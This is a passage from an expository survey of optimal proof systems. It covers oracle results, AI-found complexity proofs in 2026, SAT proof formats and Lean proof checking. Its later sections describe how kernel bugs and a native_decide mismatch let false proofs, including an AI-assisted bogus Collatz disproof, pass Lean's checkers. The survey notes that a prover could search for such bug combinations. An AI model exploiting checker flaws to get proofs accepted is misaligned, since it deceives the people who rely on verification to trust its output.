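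To avoid such shortcuts, Monroe uses sentences of which any theory can prove only finitely many. One kind identifies the k-state Turing machine that runs longest before halting. Another states that a particular string is random, meaning that no program at most half its length outputs it. Monroe conjectures that if S cannot prove the Turing machine sentence for k, then for every n, S needs a nearly exponentially long proof to show that adding the sentence to S gives no proof of a contradiction of length at most n. He finds this plausible because the Busy Beaver numbers grow so quickly with k.

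Monroe derives lower bounds on circuit size and the existence of one-way functions from conjectures of this type. He also derives Feige's hypothesis, which says that no efficient algorithm can prove unsatisfiability for most random unsatisfiable formulas with three literals per clause, even when they have few clauses. All three are major open problems. They concern random or fixed-size objects, while the nonexistence of an optimal checker concerns only how proof lengths grow.

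## 1989–2026: Why known proof techniques cannot settle the question

Most arguments in complexity theory would still hold in imaginary worlds where every computer has the same extra source of information. Researchers have constructed some such worlds with a best checker and others without one, so arguments of this kind cannot settle whether a best checker exists for real computers. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems in complexity theory by other means, but this question remained open.

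### What an oracle can show

An oracle is a fixed set O of strings that every machine may query. The machine writes down a string and can then test in one step whether it is in O. Every complexity class and every checker then has a version relative to O. The formulas in TAUT may now contain a symbol for membership in O, which keeps TAUT among the hardest problems in the version of coNP relative to O.

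A proof relativizes if it remains valid for every oracle O. Arguments based only on simulating machines, counting their steps and diagonalizing over them usually relativize, because they don't depend on what a machine can do in a single step. Messner's proof that coNE-hard sets have no optimal system is an example. A relativizing proof cannot establish a statement that is false relative to some oracle.

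An oracle result doesn't settle whether a statement is true without an oracle, or rule out a proof of it. In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle relative to which interactive proofs cannot verify everything in coNP. Two years later Adi Shamir used the sum-check protocol to prove that, without an oracle, they can verify everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The protocol treats a formula as a polynomial and evaluates it at numbers other than 0 and 1, which is impossible if the formula contains an arbitrary oracle.

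### The first oracles on each side

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed an oracle relative to which P = PSPACE. One such oracle is QBF, the set of true quantified Boolean formulas. A polynomial-space machine can answer queries to QBF itself, so the oracle doesn't let it solve any new problems. A polynomial-time machine with the oracle can solve every PSPACE problem, because each one can be translated into QBF in polynomial time. Relative to QBF, every set in PSPACE, including TAUT, is therefore in P and so has a p-optimal proof system.

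Therefore, no relativizing proof can show that TAUT has no optimal system. This is unsurprising because such a proof would also show P ≠ NP, and the same oracle rules out relativizing proofs of P ≠ NP.

In 1989, Krajíček and Pudlák used statement (5) of their theorem to construct an oracle with the opposite effect. Relative to it, some coNP set L has no machine that accepts exactly L and is fast on every sparse subset of L that is in P. A short diagonal argument produces such an oracle O. Let L contain 0^n, a string of n zeros, exactly when O has no string of length n. L is in coNP because a string of length n in O certifies that 0^n is not in L. Start with O empty, and reserve for each nondeterministic machine M an infinite set of lengths that a program can easily recognize. Then, for each M and for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, do the following.

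1. Choose a reserved length n with n^k < 2^n that is longer than any string queried in the earlier steps.
2. Check whether M accepts 0^n within n^k steps. If it does, some accepting run queries at most n^k strings, so it misses some string of length n. Put that string into O. The run is unaffected and M still accepts 0^n, but 0^n is no longer in L. M therefore doesn't accept exactly L, and the construction is finished with M.
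3. If M does not accept in time, leave O without strings of length n and go on to the next k.

For n = 100 and k = 10, the run can query at most 10^20 of about 1.3 × 10^30 strings. If step 2 never succeeds for M, every string 0^n with n reserved for M is in L. These strings form a sparse set in P, and no polynomial bounds the time M needs to accept them. Statement (5) is false relative to this oracle, so TAUT has no optimal proof system relative to it.

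### Oracles that exclude whole classes

The earlier oracles ruled out optimal proof systems only for particular sets and the sets those reduce to. In a paper at the 2025 STOC conference, Egidy and Glaßer constructed two oracles that rule out such systems for nearly every set in a large class.

Relative to one oracle, the polynomial hierarchy is infinite and no set in PSPACE outside NP has an optimal proof system. TAUT is one of these sets, because the hierarchy would collapse to NP if TAUT were in NP. The oracle's construction handles every possible checker and every set in PSPACE in turn.

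1. If adding some strings to the oracle makes f fail as a proof system for L, add them.
2. Otherwise f remains sound whatever strings the construction adds. Look for members y of L that have only long f-proofs, and try to add a short certificate for y to the oracle without giving f a short proof of y. If this works for infinitely many y, a system that reads the certificates has short proofs of them, so f is not optimal.
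3. If it does not work, adding a certificate for y always gives f a short proof of y. In that case L already has short proofs. One guesses a certificate for y, runs f as if the oracle contained it, and accepts y if f does. This never accepts a string outside L, because f is sound under every addition. L is therefore in NP.

In outline, f either fails as a checker, fails to be optimal, or shows that L was already in NP. The full construction must also keep the additions to the oracle from changing which strings belong to L, since the machine that decides L can query the oracle too.

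In 1985, Andrew Yao constructed an oracle relative to which the hierarchy is infinite. To keep it infinite, Egidy and Glaßer start from Yao's oracle and carry out all their steps on top of it. Their additions are sparse, and a theorem from 1986 implies that sparse additions cannot collapse an infinite hierarchy.

The other oracle applies to every set whose members a program can list. Relative to it, such a set can have an optimal proof system only if it is in NQP, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in quasi-polynomial time, meaning 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c. With c = 2, this time bound is 2^100 for an input of 1,024 symbols. NP ≠ coNP also holds relative to this oracle. The result does not settle whether sets in NQP but outside NP have optimal proof systems.

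This construction is much harder because the machines may run for arbitrarily long and may query large parts of the oracle. Egidy and Glaßer use the fact that a computation of t steps cannot query every string of any given length greater than log t, since there are more than t such strings. The oracle can therefore encode facts about very long computations in comparatively short strings that those computations do not query.

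The same oracle blocks Messner's strategy for finding complex sets with optimal proof systems. Messner proved that there are arbitrarily complex sets with algorithms that are optimal on their members, and hoped to turn such algorithms into optimal proof systems. For paddable sets such as TAUT, an optimal algorithm gives a p-optimal proof system. Relative to this oracle, however, many sets outside NQP have optimal algorithms, but none of them has an optimal proof system. A relativizing proof therefore cannot extend the result from paddable sets to all sets.

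### Hiding advice in an oracle

In February 2026 Egidy constructed an oracle that gives the opposite answer while keeping the polynomial hierarchy infinite. Two oracle constructions are usually hard to combine, because strings added for one may interfere with the other. *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* gives a general method for combining them. It calls a statement sparse-oracle-independent if giving machines access to a sparse oracle never changes whether the statement is true. "The polynomial hierarchy is infinite" is one such statement. If a sparse construction works on top of any starting oracle, one can start with an oracle that makes the independent statement true, and the statement will stay true after the sparse strings are added.

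Relative to the new oracle, every set in PSPACE has a p-optimal system, and so do some sets of arbitrarily high complexity. The idea comes from the checker with one bit of advice, which uses an infinite table to look up whether a given program makes errors on inputs of a given length. Egidy stores this table in the oracle. For a set L in PSPACE, a program i and a length n, the oracle contains a certain code word exactly when program i outputs only members of L on inputs of length n.

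In the original construction, only the checker had access to the advice, but every machine can query an oracle. Program i might query its own code word and output a string outside L if the oracle contains that word. Including the code word would then be wrong, and omitting it could be wrong too. Whether a string belongs to L might also depend on the code word.

Egidy avoids this by making the code words too long for the computations they describe to query. Suppose program i takes at most n² steps on an input of n symbols, so that its output has at most n² symbols, and the machine deciding L uses at most m³ cells of memory on an input of m symbols. On the program's output, the machine then uses at most (n²)³ = n^6 cells, so neither the program nor the machine can query a code word of more than n^6 zeros. The construction proceeds from shorter strings to longer ones, so everything that determines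 whether program i makes an error is already fixed when the construction reaches this code word.

The p-optimal system must be able to query the code word, so its proofs must be at least as long as the code word. For n = 10, a ten-symbol proof grows to more than a million symbols, though the increase is still polynomial for each program.

The oracle contains only strings of zeros, at most one of each length, so it is sparse and Egidy can combine it with an infinite hierarchy. The method does not work for coNE-hard sets, because their machines can make exponentially long queries and polynomial padding cannot hide a code word from them. Messner's theorem, which holds relative to every oracle, shows that no other method could work for these sets either.

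For the sets of arbitrarily high complexity, Egidy uses a different trick. Given a time bound t, 0^n belongs to the set if the oracle contains a certain code word of length about t(n). The construction adds that code word exactly when some machine that doesn't query words of this length rejects 0^n, which makes the machine wrong. Deciding the set therefore takes time at least about t. But every member has the same kind of proof, namely that its code word is in the oracle, and this is enough to give a p-optimal system.

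Egidy also combined the 2025 construction with an oracle that Ker-I Ko published in 1989, obtaining a world where the hierarchy collapses above NP but below PSPACE, and where no set in PSPACE outside NP has an optimal system. There are now oracles for all four combinations:

| Polynomial hierarchy | TAUT has a p-optimal system | TAUT has no optimal system |
|---|---|---|
| collapses | Baker, Gill and Solovay | Egidy, February 2026 |
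| is infinite | Egidy, February 2026 | Egidy and Glaßer |

Even if someone proved that the polynomial hierarchy is infinite, or that it collapses at some unspecified level, no relativizing argument could derive an answer about TAUT from that result. A collapse to NP = coNP would be different, because TAUT would then have a polynomially bounded proof system.

The February oracle also rules out an infinite hierarchy as a natural candidate in Pudlák's search for a plausible conjecture that implies, by a relativizing proof, that TAUT has no optimal system. For all but one pair of the conjectures Pudlák considers, researchers have now either proved that one implies the other or found an oracle relative to which it does not.

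### A checker that runs its own improvement

In May 2026 Egidy constructed an oracle relative to which the polynomial hierarchy is infinite and TAUT has neither an optimal proof checker nor a recursive jump operator, a program that improves any given checker. Khaniki had asked whether TAUT must have such an operator if it has no optimal checker. Egidy's oracle rules out a relativizing proof that it must.

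To defeat a proposed jump operator J, Egidy builds a checker W that contains J's program and applies it to W's own code. This is possible because Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem lets a program obtain and use its own code. The result, J(W), is the code of a checker supposedly stronger than W. W simulates J(W) if the oracle contains a certain code word, and otherwise behaves like an ordinary, fixed checker.

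J can fail in three ways. It may never finish on some input, it may turn a sound checker into something that is not a checker for TAUT, or it may turn a checker into one that the original already simulates. Egidy first tries to add strings to the oracle that cause either of the first two failures. If that is impossible, J(W) must be a checker for TAUT, and it is safe to add the code word. W then simulates J(W), so J fails in the third way.

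The trick doesn't work unchanged without the oracle. One could write a checker W that always runs J(W), but J is guaranteed to produce a sound checker only when its input is sound. The soundness of W and J(W) would then depend on each other, so both could be unsound. With the oracle, the code word avoids this circularity because the construction adds it only after making sure that J(W) is sound.

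Egidy excludes optimal systems by ensuring that no disjoint NP pair is complete, which is enough by Razborov's theorem. Given a candidate complete pair, defined by two machines M and N, Egidy defines a pair (A, B) that should not reduce to it. For certain lengths n, 0^n is in A if the oracle has a string of length n beginning with 00, and in B if it has one beginning with 01. A proposed reduction f from (A, B) to the candidate pair fails if the construction can put 0^n into A while M rejects f(0^n), or into B while N rejects f(0^n).

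Suppose it can do neither. Then M accepts f(0^n) when any string beginning with 00 is added, and N accepts it when any string beginning with 01 is added. For n = 100 there are 2^98 strings of each kind, and each accepting run can query only polynomially many. So there is a string of each kind such that neither machine's accepting run queries the string added for the other. Adding both strings makes M and N both accept f(0^n), so the proposed pair is not disjoint.

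Such a separation is unusual, since Messner's sets have recursive jump operators without any oracle. Proving outright that TAUT has neither an optimal system nor a recursive jump operator would also prove NP ≠ coNP, so an oracle is currently the best available evidence for a negative answer to Khaniki's question.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a set of clauses with at most three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs, found by their AI models, that the hypothesis is false.

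Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for n variables and m clauses of any fixed maximum size as

(n + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reaches the same bound and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computer-checked proof in Lean has (log log n)² in place of log log n, which still refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

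The improvement over exhaustive search grows slowly with the number of variables, n. If the hidden constant in the exponent were 1 and logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would still be n at 65,536 variables. It would fall to three quarters of n at 2^64 variables and half of n at 2^256.

The new algorithm can be used as a proof checker, with the record of its run as the proof. It then gives proofs of length 2^(o(n)) that unsatisfiable sets of small clauses are unsatisfiable. Resolution cannot match this, because Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that it needs proofs of length 2^(cn), for some c > 0, on random sets of three-literal clauses with a suitable fixed ratio of clauses to variables. But resolution was already known not to be optimal, and the new checker probably doesn't surpass strong proof systems. Extended Frege p-simulates it if S^1_2 can prove the algorithm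 correct, and P(ZFC) does if only ZFC can.

The refutation is also far from giving an optimal checker. One exists if E = NE, which requires turning T nondeterministic steps into a number of ordinary steps polynomial in T, at least when T is exponential in the input length. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm gives a simulation of T nondeterministic steps in time

2^(O(T (log log T)³ / √(log T))),

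which is still nearly exponential in T. Nor does it speed up all NP problems. The best algorithm for the travelling salesman problem still takes about 2^n steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT introduces too many variables.

### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP from the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns circuits that compute polynomials by addition and multiplication. The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of all products of n entries with one from each row and no two in the same column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on some products, and polynomial-size circuits can compute it. Valiant conjectured that no polynomial-size circuits can compute the permanent.

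Aaronson (2026) reports the exact bounds in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs circuits of size exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), and OpenAI's gives exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))). Both apply over all fields except those where 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent equals the determinant. The larger bound has the form n^((log n)^(1/3)), which grows only slightly faster than any polynomial. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, it is about n^2.4 for n = 1,000,000. The best known circuits for the permanent have size about 2^n.

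A strong form of P ≠ NP is known to imply VP ≠ VNP, but VP ≠ VNP is not known to imply P ≠ NP. As Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains, an algebraic circuit has to produce the right polynomial for any input numbers, while an ordinary computer works on strings of zeros and ones and can take many more shortcuts.

The known link to proof complexity also goes in the wrong direction. In 2014 Joshua Grochow and Toniann Pitassi showed that a superpolynomial lower bound for a proof system whose proofs are algebraic circuits would imply VP ≠ VNP. That system is at least as strong as extended Frege. The converse is not known, so a proof of VP ≠ VNP would not by itself give a lower bound for that system or for Frege.

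The methods may matter more than the theorem. According to Aaronson, both proofs appear to compress the circuits somehow and then diagonalize. This should let them avoid the "natural proofs" barrier, a result of Razborov and Steven Rudich that rules out a wide range of circuit lower-bound proofs if secure pseudorandom functions exist. Aaronson expects the proofs also get around an algebraic version of the relativization barrier, but doesn't yet know how. An argument against optimal checkers would need a similar way to strengthen diagonalization, since the diagonal proof that works for Messner's set fails for TAUT by only a polynomial margin. It would have to apply to nondeterministic guessing as well as arithmetic. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang, 2026) cites remarks to *New Scientist* by Varun Kanade of Oxford, who thinks P versus NP will still require new methods.

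### The question in December 2026

Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI's models had produced by October 7. They include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about approximation algorithms, and of L = BPL, which means randomness does not help algorithms with logarithmic memory. None of the titles concerns NP versus coNP, lower bounds for Frege systems or optimal proof systems.

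More lower bounds followed in November. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. He had expected this lower bound to be almost as hard to prove as P ≠ NP, and he now thinks a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. His confidence that P ≠ NP has hardly changed. It was 97% before the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 95% after it, and 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

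On November 28, 2026, The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* still listed P versus NP as unsolved. Krajíček and Pudlák's conjecture that no optimal checker exists was therefore also unproved, since it would imply P ≠ NP. No one had constructed an optimal checker either.

If Aaronson is right about P ≠ NP, the question about checkers will probably stay open longer than P versus NP. Even a proof of NP ≠ coNP would not settle it. NP ≠ coNP holds relative to the oracles of 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, but TAUT has a p-optimal checker relative to the February 2026 oracle and no optimal checker relative to the others. Any proof that settles the question must therefore use a technique that does not relativize.

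## 2013–2026: How the checkers used for solver and AI proofs have been strengthened

A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for an assignment that makes a propositional formula true. If it finds one, anyone can check the assignment. If it reports that none exists, the formula's negation should be a tautology, and a user who doesn't trust the solver needs a proof of this. Researchers have replaced the checkers for such proofs several times since 2013. Mathematicians rely on another checker, the kernel of the proof assistant Lean, for proofs written by AI.

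### From resolution traces to DRAT

When a modern solver reaches a dead end, it learns a new clause that rules the dead end out. A chain of resolution steps derives this clause from earlier ones. In 2003 Lintao Zhang and Sharad Malik made a solver record these chains, which gives a resolution proof but can take a lot of space. In the same year, Evgueni Goldberg and Yakov Novikov proposed recording only the learned clauses. Their checker assumes that a learned clause is false and applies unit propagation. Whenever all but one of the literals in any clause are false, it sets the remaining literal to true. If this leads to a contradiction, the learned clause follows from the earlier ones.

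For three pigeons and two holes, such a proof has two lines, "not 1a" and the empty clause. The checker tests the first line by assuming that pigeon 1 sits in hole a. Pigeons 2 and 3 must then both sit in hole b, which a clause forbids. The resolution refutation of the same clauses took ten steps. The format is no stronger than resolution, though, because one can expand every check into resolution steps.

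In 2013 and 2014 Marijn Heule, Warren Hunt and Nathan Wetzler developed the format DRAT, which became the standard in the annual SAT Competition. It lets a proof delete clauses, so the checker does not have to search through those the solver has discarded. It also has a new inference rule, RAT, which can add clauses that do not follow from the formula. A proof may add a clause C containing a literal x if unit propagation can justify every clause produced by resolving C on x with a clause that contains "not x". If an assignment satisfies the old clauses but not C, changing x to true satisfies both the old clauses and C, so adding C cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

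RAT can introduce abbreviations. To let a new variable x stand for "a and b", a proof first adds "x or not a or not b", which RAT allows because no clause contains "not x" yet. It then adds "not x or a" and "not x or b". DRAT therefore p-simulates extended resolution, and in 2018 Benjamin Kiesl, Adrián Rebola-Pardo and Heule proved the converse. Adding RAT alone thus raised solvers' proofs from the strength of resolution to that of extended Frege.

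The proofs that solvers produce can still be enormous. In 2016 Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in two colours gives the same colour to some a, b and c with a² + b² = c². Their DRAT proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, although a 68-gigabyte file is enough to reconstruct it. The proof for a similar colouring problem, Schur number five, takes up two petabytes.

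### Shorter proofs without new variables

A solver has trouble using abbreviations because it has to guess which ones will help. In 2017 Heule, Kiesl and Armin Biere proposed a rule called propagation redundancy (PR) that often makes them unnecessary. A proof may add a clause C if it also supplies a witness, a partial assignment that satisfies C. The checker uses unit propagation to confirm that any assignment satisfying the formula but not C will still satisfy the formula after the witness overwrites part of it.

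For the pigeonhole formulas with n holes, the proof adds clauses of the form "pigeon i is not in hole n, or the last pigeon is not in hole j". The witness swaps the two pigeons. Once the proof has all these clauses for a given i, unit propagation shows that pigeon i is not in hole n. The first n pigeons must therefore fit into n − 1 holes, and the argument repeats. Cook and Reckhow used the same swap in their inductive proof but needed a new variable for each entry of the new arrangement.

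| Holes | Clauses in the formula | Clauses in the extended resolution proof | New variables in that proof | Clauses in the PR proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 561 | 3,685 | 330 | 385 |
| 20 | 4,221 | 49,420 | 2,660 | 2,870 |

The PR proof has fewer clauses than the formula. The extended resolution proof grows like n⁴ and the PR proof like n³, a difference that doesn't matter for simulation. In 2018 Heule and Biere wrote a program that turns any PR proof into a DRAT proof, using one new variable and increasing the size at most quadratically. PR is therefore asymptotically no stronger than DRAT.

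The two systems' rules matter more when proofs may not introduce new variables. Sam Buss and Neil Thapen showed in 2019 that RAT proofs without new variables can become exponentially shorter if they may delete clauses. Deletion helps because a new RAT clause must pass a test against every current clause that contains the opposite literal, and deleting clauses leaves fewer tests to fail.

### VeriPB and symmetry

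VeriPB, which Stephan Gocht, Jakob Nordström and colleagues developed, replaces clauses with linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. A proof can add inequalities, multiply them by whole numbers, or divide them and round the result. For example, suppose no two of x, y and z can both be 1. That gives the inequalities x + y ≤ 1, x + z ≤ 1 and y + z ≤ 1, which add up to 2x + 2y + 2z ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding down gives x + y + z ≤ 1.

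With ten holes and eleven pigeons, nine steps of this kind per hole show that the hole contains at most one pigeon. Adding the ten results gives at most ten pigeons in total, but the eleven pigeon clauses give at least eleven. A single VeriPB line can carry out a chain of additions and a division, so this proof needs 91 lines, though some refer to ten or more earlier inequalities.

VeriPB's larger advance was in symmetry breaking. Many formulas stay the same when their variables are renamed, for example by exchanging two pigeons in a pigeonhole formula, and a solver may search through every renamed copy of the same dead end. To avoid this, a program can add constraints that keep only the assignment that comes first in dictionary order from each group of symmetric ones. These constraints do not follow from the formula. When several symmetries overlap, a witness that establishes one constraint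 may violate another that the proof has already added.

Bart Bogaerts, Gocht, Ciaran McCreesh and Nordström solved this problem in 2022 with the dominance rule. To add a constraint, a proof shows that any assignment violating it can be turned into a strictly smaller one that still satisfies the original formula. The smaller assignment may violate constraints added earlier, but then the same argument applies again. There are only finitely many assignments, so this process ends at one that satisfies all the constraints.

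The first version of this method compared assignments as binary numbers, so a symmetry that moved 1,000 variables required coefficients of about 300 digits. In 2025, Markus Anders and colleagues replaced these numbers with auxiliary variables that encode the comparison bit by bit, which made proof checking orders of magnitude faster on formulas with large symmetries.

The dominance rule may also make some proofs asymptotically shorter. Leszek Kołodziejczyk and Thapen showed in 2024 that VeriPB with this rule simulates G_1, a system that allows limited reasoning with quantifiers over truth values. G_1 is the next level above extended Frege in a standard hierarchy, but nobody has proved that G_1 is strictly stronger. They also showed that extended resolution can handle any single symmetry, so any advantage over it would have to come from combining several symmetries.

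Benchmarks cannot settle whether any single proof checker can be best. A long DRAT proof of a formula shows only that a particular solver did not find a shorter one. Even a proved separation between two proof systems would rule out only the weaker system as the best checker.

### Checkers that a proof assistant has proved correct

A checker is also a program and may contain errors. DRAT proofs are awkward to verify because the checker has to search for the clauses that unit propagation uses. In 2017 Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues introduced LRAT, a format that lists these clauses in order, so the checker only has to follow the list. An untrusted program converts DRAT to LRAT, and a much simpler program, which Cruz-Filipe's group proved correct in the proof assistants Coq and ACL2, checks the result. A verified checker of this kind confirmed the two-petabyte proof about Schur number five.

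In 2021, Yong Kiam Tan, Heule and Magnus Myreen built cake_lpr, a checker for PR proofs, and verified it down to the machine code in the proof assistant HOL4. CakePB, a related program, is verified in the same way and checks proofs in a version of VeriPB's format. Users of either checker have to trust HOL4, the hardware and the formal description of the machine, but not the checker's source code or compiler.

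By the soundness lemma, a proof assistant's own logic p-simulates any checker verified in it. Even the weak theory S^1_2 proves the natural form of soundness for DRAT. But the usual soundness argument for the dominance rule relies on the smallest of up to 2^n assignments, which seems to need stronger induction than S^1_2 has.

The verified checker is still useful despite the lemma, because writing out its run as a proof could make the proof far longer. If this squared the length, the 200-terabyte colouring proof would grow to 4 × 10^28 bytes.

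### Lean's kernel

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. Users and AI systems usually write short commands, called tactics, which large programs turn into these expressions. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that the expression has the right type. An error in a tactic may stop Lean from finding a proof, but it should not make the kernel accept an invalid one.

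Lean's logic is about as strong as ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Most proofs use only three axioms: the axiom of choice, one that makes equivalent statements equal, and one about grouping objects that count as the same.

Kernels also carry out computations, so a short proof can take a long time to check. In the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean kernels, the official kernel checks a 317-kilobyte test file in 0.06 seconds but takes 14 seconds on a 111-kilobyte one. The fastest kernel there checks the second file more than 11,000 times faster. To fit Lean into the Cook–Reckhow definition, we have to count the running time as part of a proof's length, as in the universal checker U. The same proof may then have different lengths under two kernels for the same logic.

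### AI proofs with Lean versions

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including new lower bounds for circuits that compute the permanent. According to its 249-page paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that someone still has to read the formal statements to decide whether they express the intended questions.

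Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes the largest formal proof of the year. A team of Claude agents worked for eleven days and produced about 13 million lines of code, with 29,511 theorems and some 533,000 supporting lemmas. Building everything from scratch takes 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, or about 563 core-hours, including the time to run both the tactics and the kernel. Moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed a quarter of the proof files, so adopting even a new version of the same system can take a lot of work.

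Of the two November proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic's has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean, while OpenAI's has 30 pages and 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). That is about 1,000 lines per page for Anthropic's and 15,000 for OpenAI's. OpenAI's Lean version covers only circuits that compute the permanent exactly. Only the paper proves the lower bound for circuits that approximate the permanent as closely as desired. In late November, Zhang reported that no mathematician had yet checked all of Anthropic's proof by hand.

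Line counts like these are a poor guide to how long a proof has to be. In the Fermat project, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of declarations elsewhere in the project, because agents proved each theorem separately. A shorter proof could use the same logic and kernel.

Not every AI proof has a formal version, either. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's October release on 372 open problems and found complete Lean certificates for 42% of them. At that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The match is easy to check for one major result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

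A tool called comparator automates part of this check. A person writes the intended statement in a reference file, and comparator confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement using only the permitted axioms. It also replays the proof through the kernel. Anthropic used comparator on the Fermat proof, and OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* provides files for checking OpenAI's fluid-flow proofs in the same way. Comparator does not check whether the reference file expresses the right theorem.

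### Independent kernels and the bugs of 2026

A second kernel by a different programmer can catch errors in the first. Anthropic checked the Fermat proof with nanoda, a kernel Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and nanoda accepted every declaration. In late 2026 the Arena listed 36 kernels and variants, written in languages including COBOL and TeX, and tested them on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs.

The Arena also measures how long the kernels take, calculating a standard processor time from the number of instructions they run. Its largest test is Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which takes up 5.9 gigabytes when written out for the kernels. Another test is a 1.5-gigabyte proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

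| Kernel | Mathlib | Navier–Stokes and Euler |
|---|---|---|
| official | 33.7 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
| nanoda | 16.0 minutes | about 8 minutes |
| nano-lean | 63 seconds | about 16 seconds |
| lean4lean | 40.3 minutes | wrongly rejects it |

Nano-lean is 32 times as fast as the official kernel on Mathlib, but it checks the same files, so the proofs are no shorter. Nine of the 36 entries in the Lean Kernel Arena accept at least one invalid proof. One of the nine, a kernel that AI agents wrote entirely by themselves, accepts two, according to the Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*.

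It is not always clear what a kernel should accept. Joachim Breitner, who runs the Arena, asked in *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026) whether the specification is whatever the official kernel does, including its odd behaviour in corner cases. The Arena has 30 tests of such cases and prescribes no answer for them.

The official kernel had serious bugs too. Lean's release notes of July 22, 2026 describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use this bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect comparator.

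Three days later Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce and publish a false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel had failed to check certain parameters in the definitions of data types, and comparator did not catch the error either. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the example to a short proof of "False" on July 28, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

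The disproof also passed an outdated version of nanoda. According to the official postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, this required two unrelated bugs. Nanoda checked the parameters, but until a week earlier it had failed to check a type name elsewhere. The disproof was built so that the old nanoda accepted the expression that the official kernel ignored. Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug.

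Someone who accepts only proofs that pass both kernels therefore relies on no proof exploiting errors in both at once. This protects well against accidental errors, but less well against a prover that searches for such combinations. The kernels must also be independent. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of these data types is a port of the original.

Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, dated August 10, 2026, list several further fixes. Another of these bugs affected users of comparator, while others required a malicious program in the kernel's process.

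### Faster checking and what it adds to the trusted code

Some kernels save time by skipping work that should be unnecessary. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental kernel that does not compare the types of two proofs when the surrounding expressions are already known to be well formed. Anyone who relies on this kernel must trust both its code and the argument that the shortcut is safe.

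Lean's native_decide command compiles a computation into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer as an axiom, so the kernel doesn't have to do the computation. A user then has to trust the compiler and the fast low-level versions of Lean's functions.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how this can fail. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. When the starting position was astronomically large, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. The security company used both versions to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction in a few lines. The kernel worked correctly, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the theorem included the extra one from native_decide. The developers fixed the mismatch within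 five days.

Lean uses the same kind of shortcut for proofs from SAT solvers. Its bv_decide command, which proves statements about fixed-length bit strings, calls a solver and runs a checker on the resulting LRAT proof. This checker has been proved sound in Lean, but Lean runs it as compiled code and trusts the output. Having the kernel verify the checker's whole run would avoid this extra trust but could take far too long.

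## What follows for a final trusted verifier of AI provers

An AI prover may write proofs that nobody can read, and a common proposal is to have a small trusted program check them. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people would then need to understand only the specification and the verifier, which could be a few hundred lines of code. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI system attach a machine-checkable proof to each answer.

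If no optimal checker exists, some other sound verifier will eventually far outperform any verifier we choose as final, and replacing the chosen one will take more than better programming. Nobody seems to have published this argument about AI verifiers, but it follows from the theorems of proof complexity.

### The upgrade dilemma

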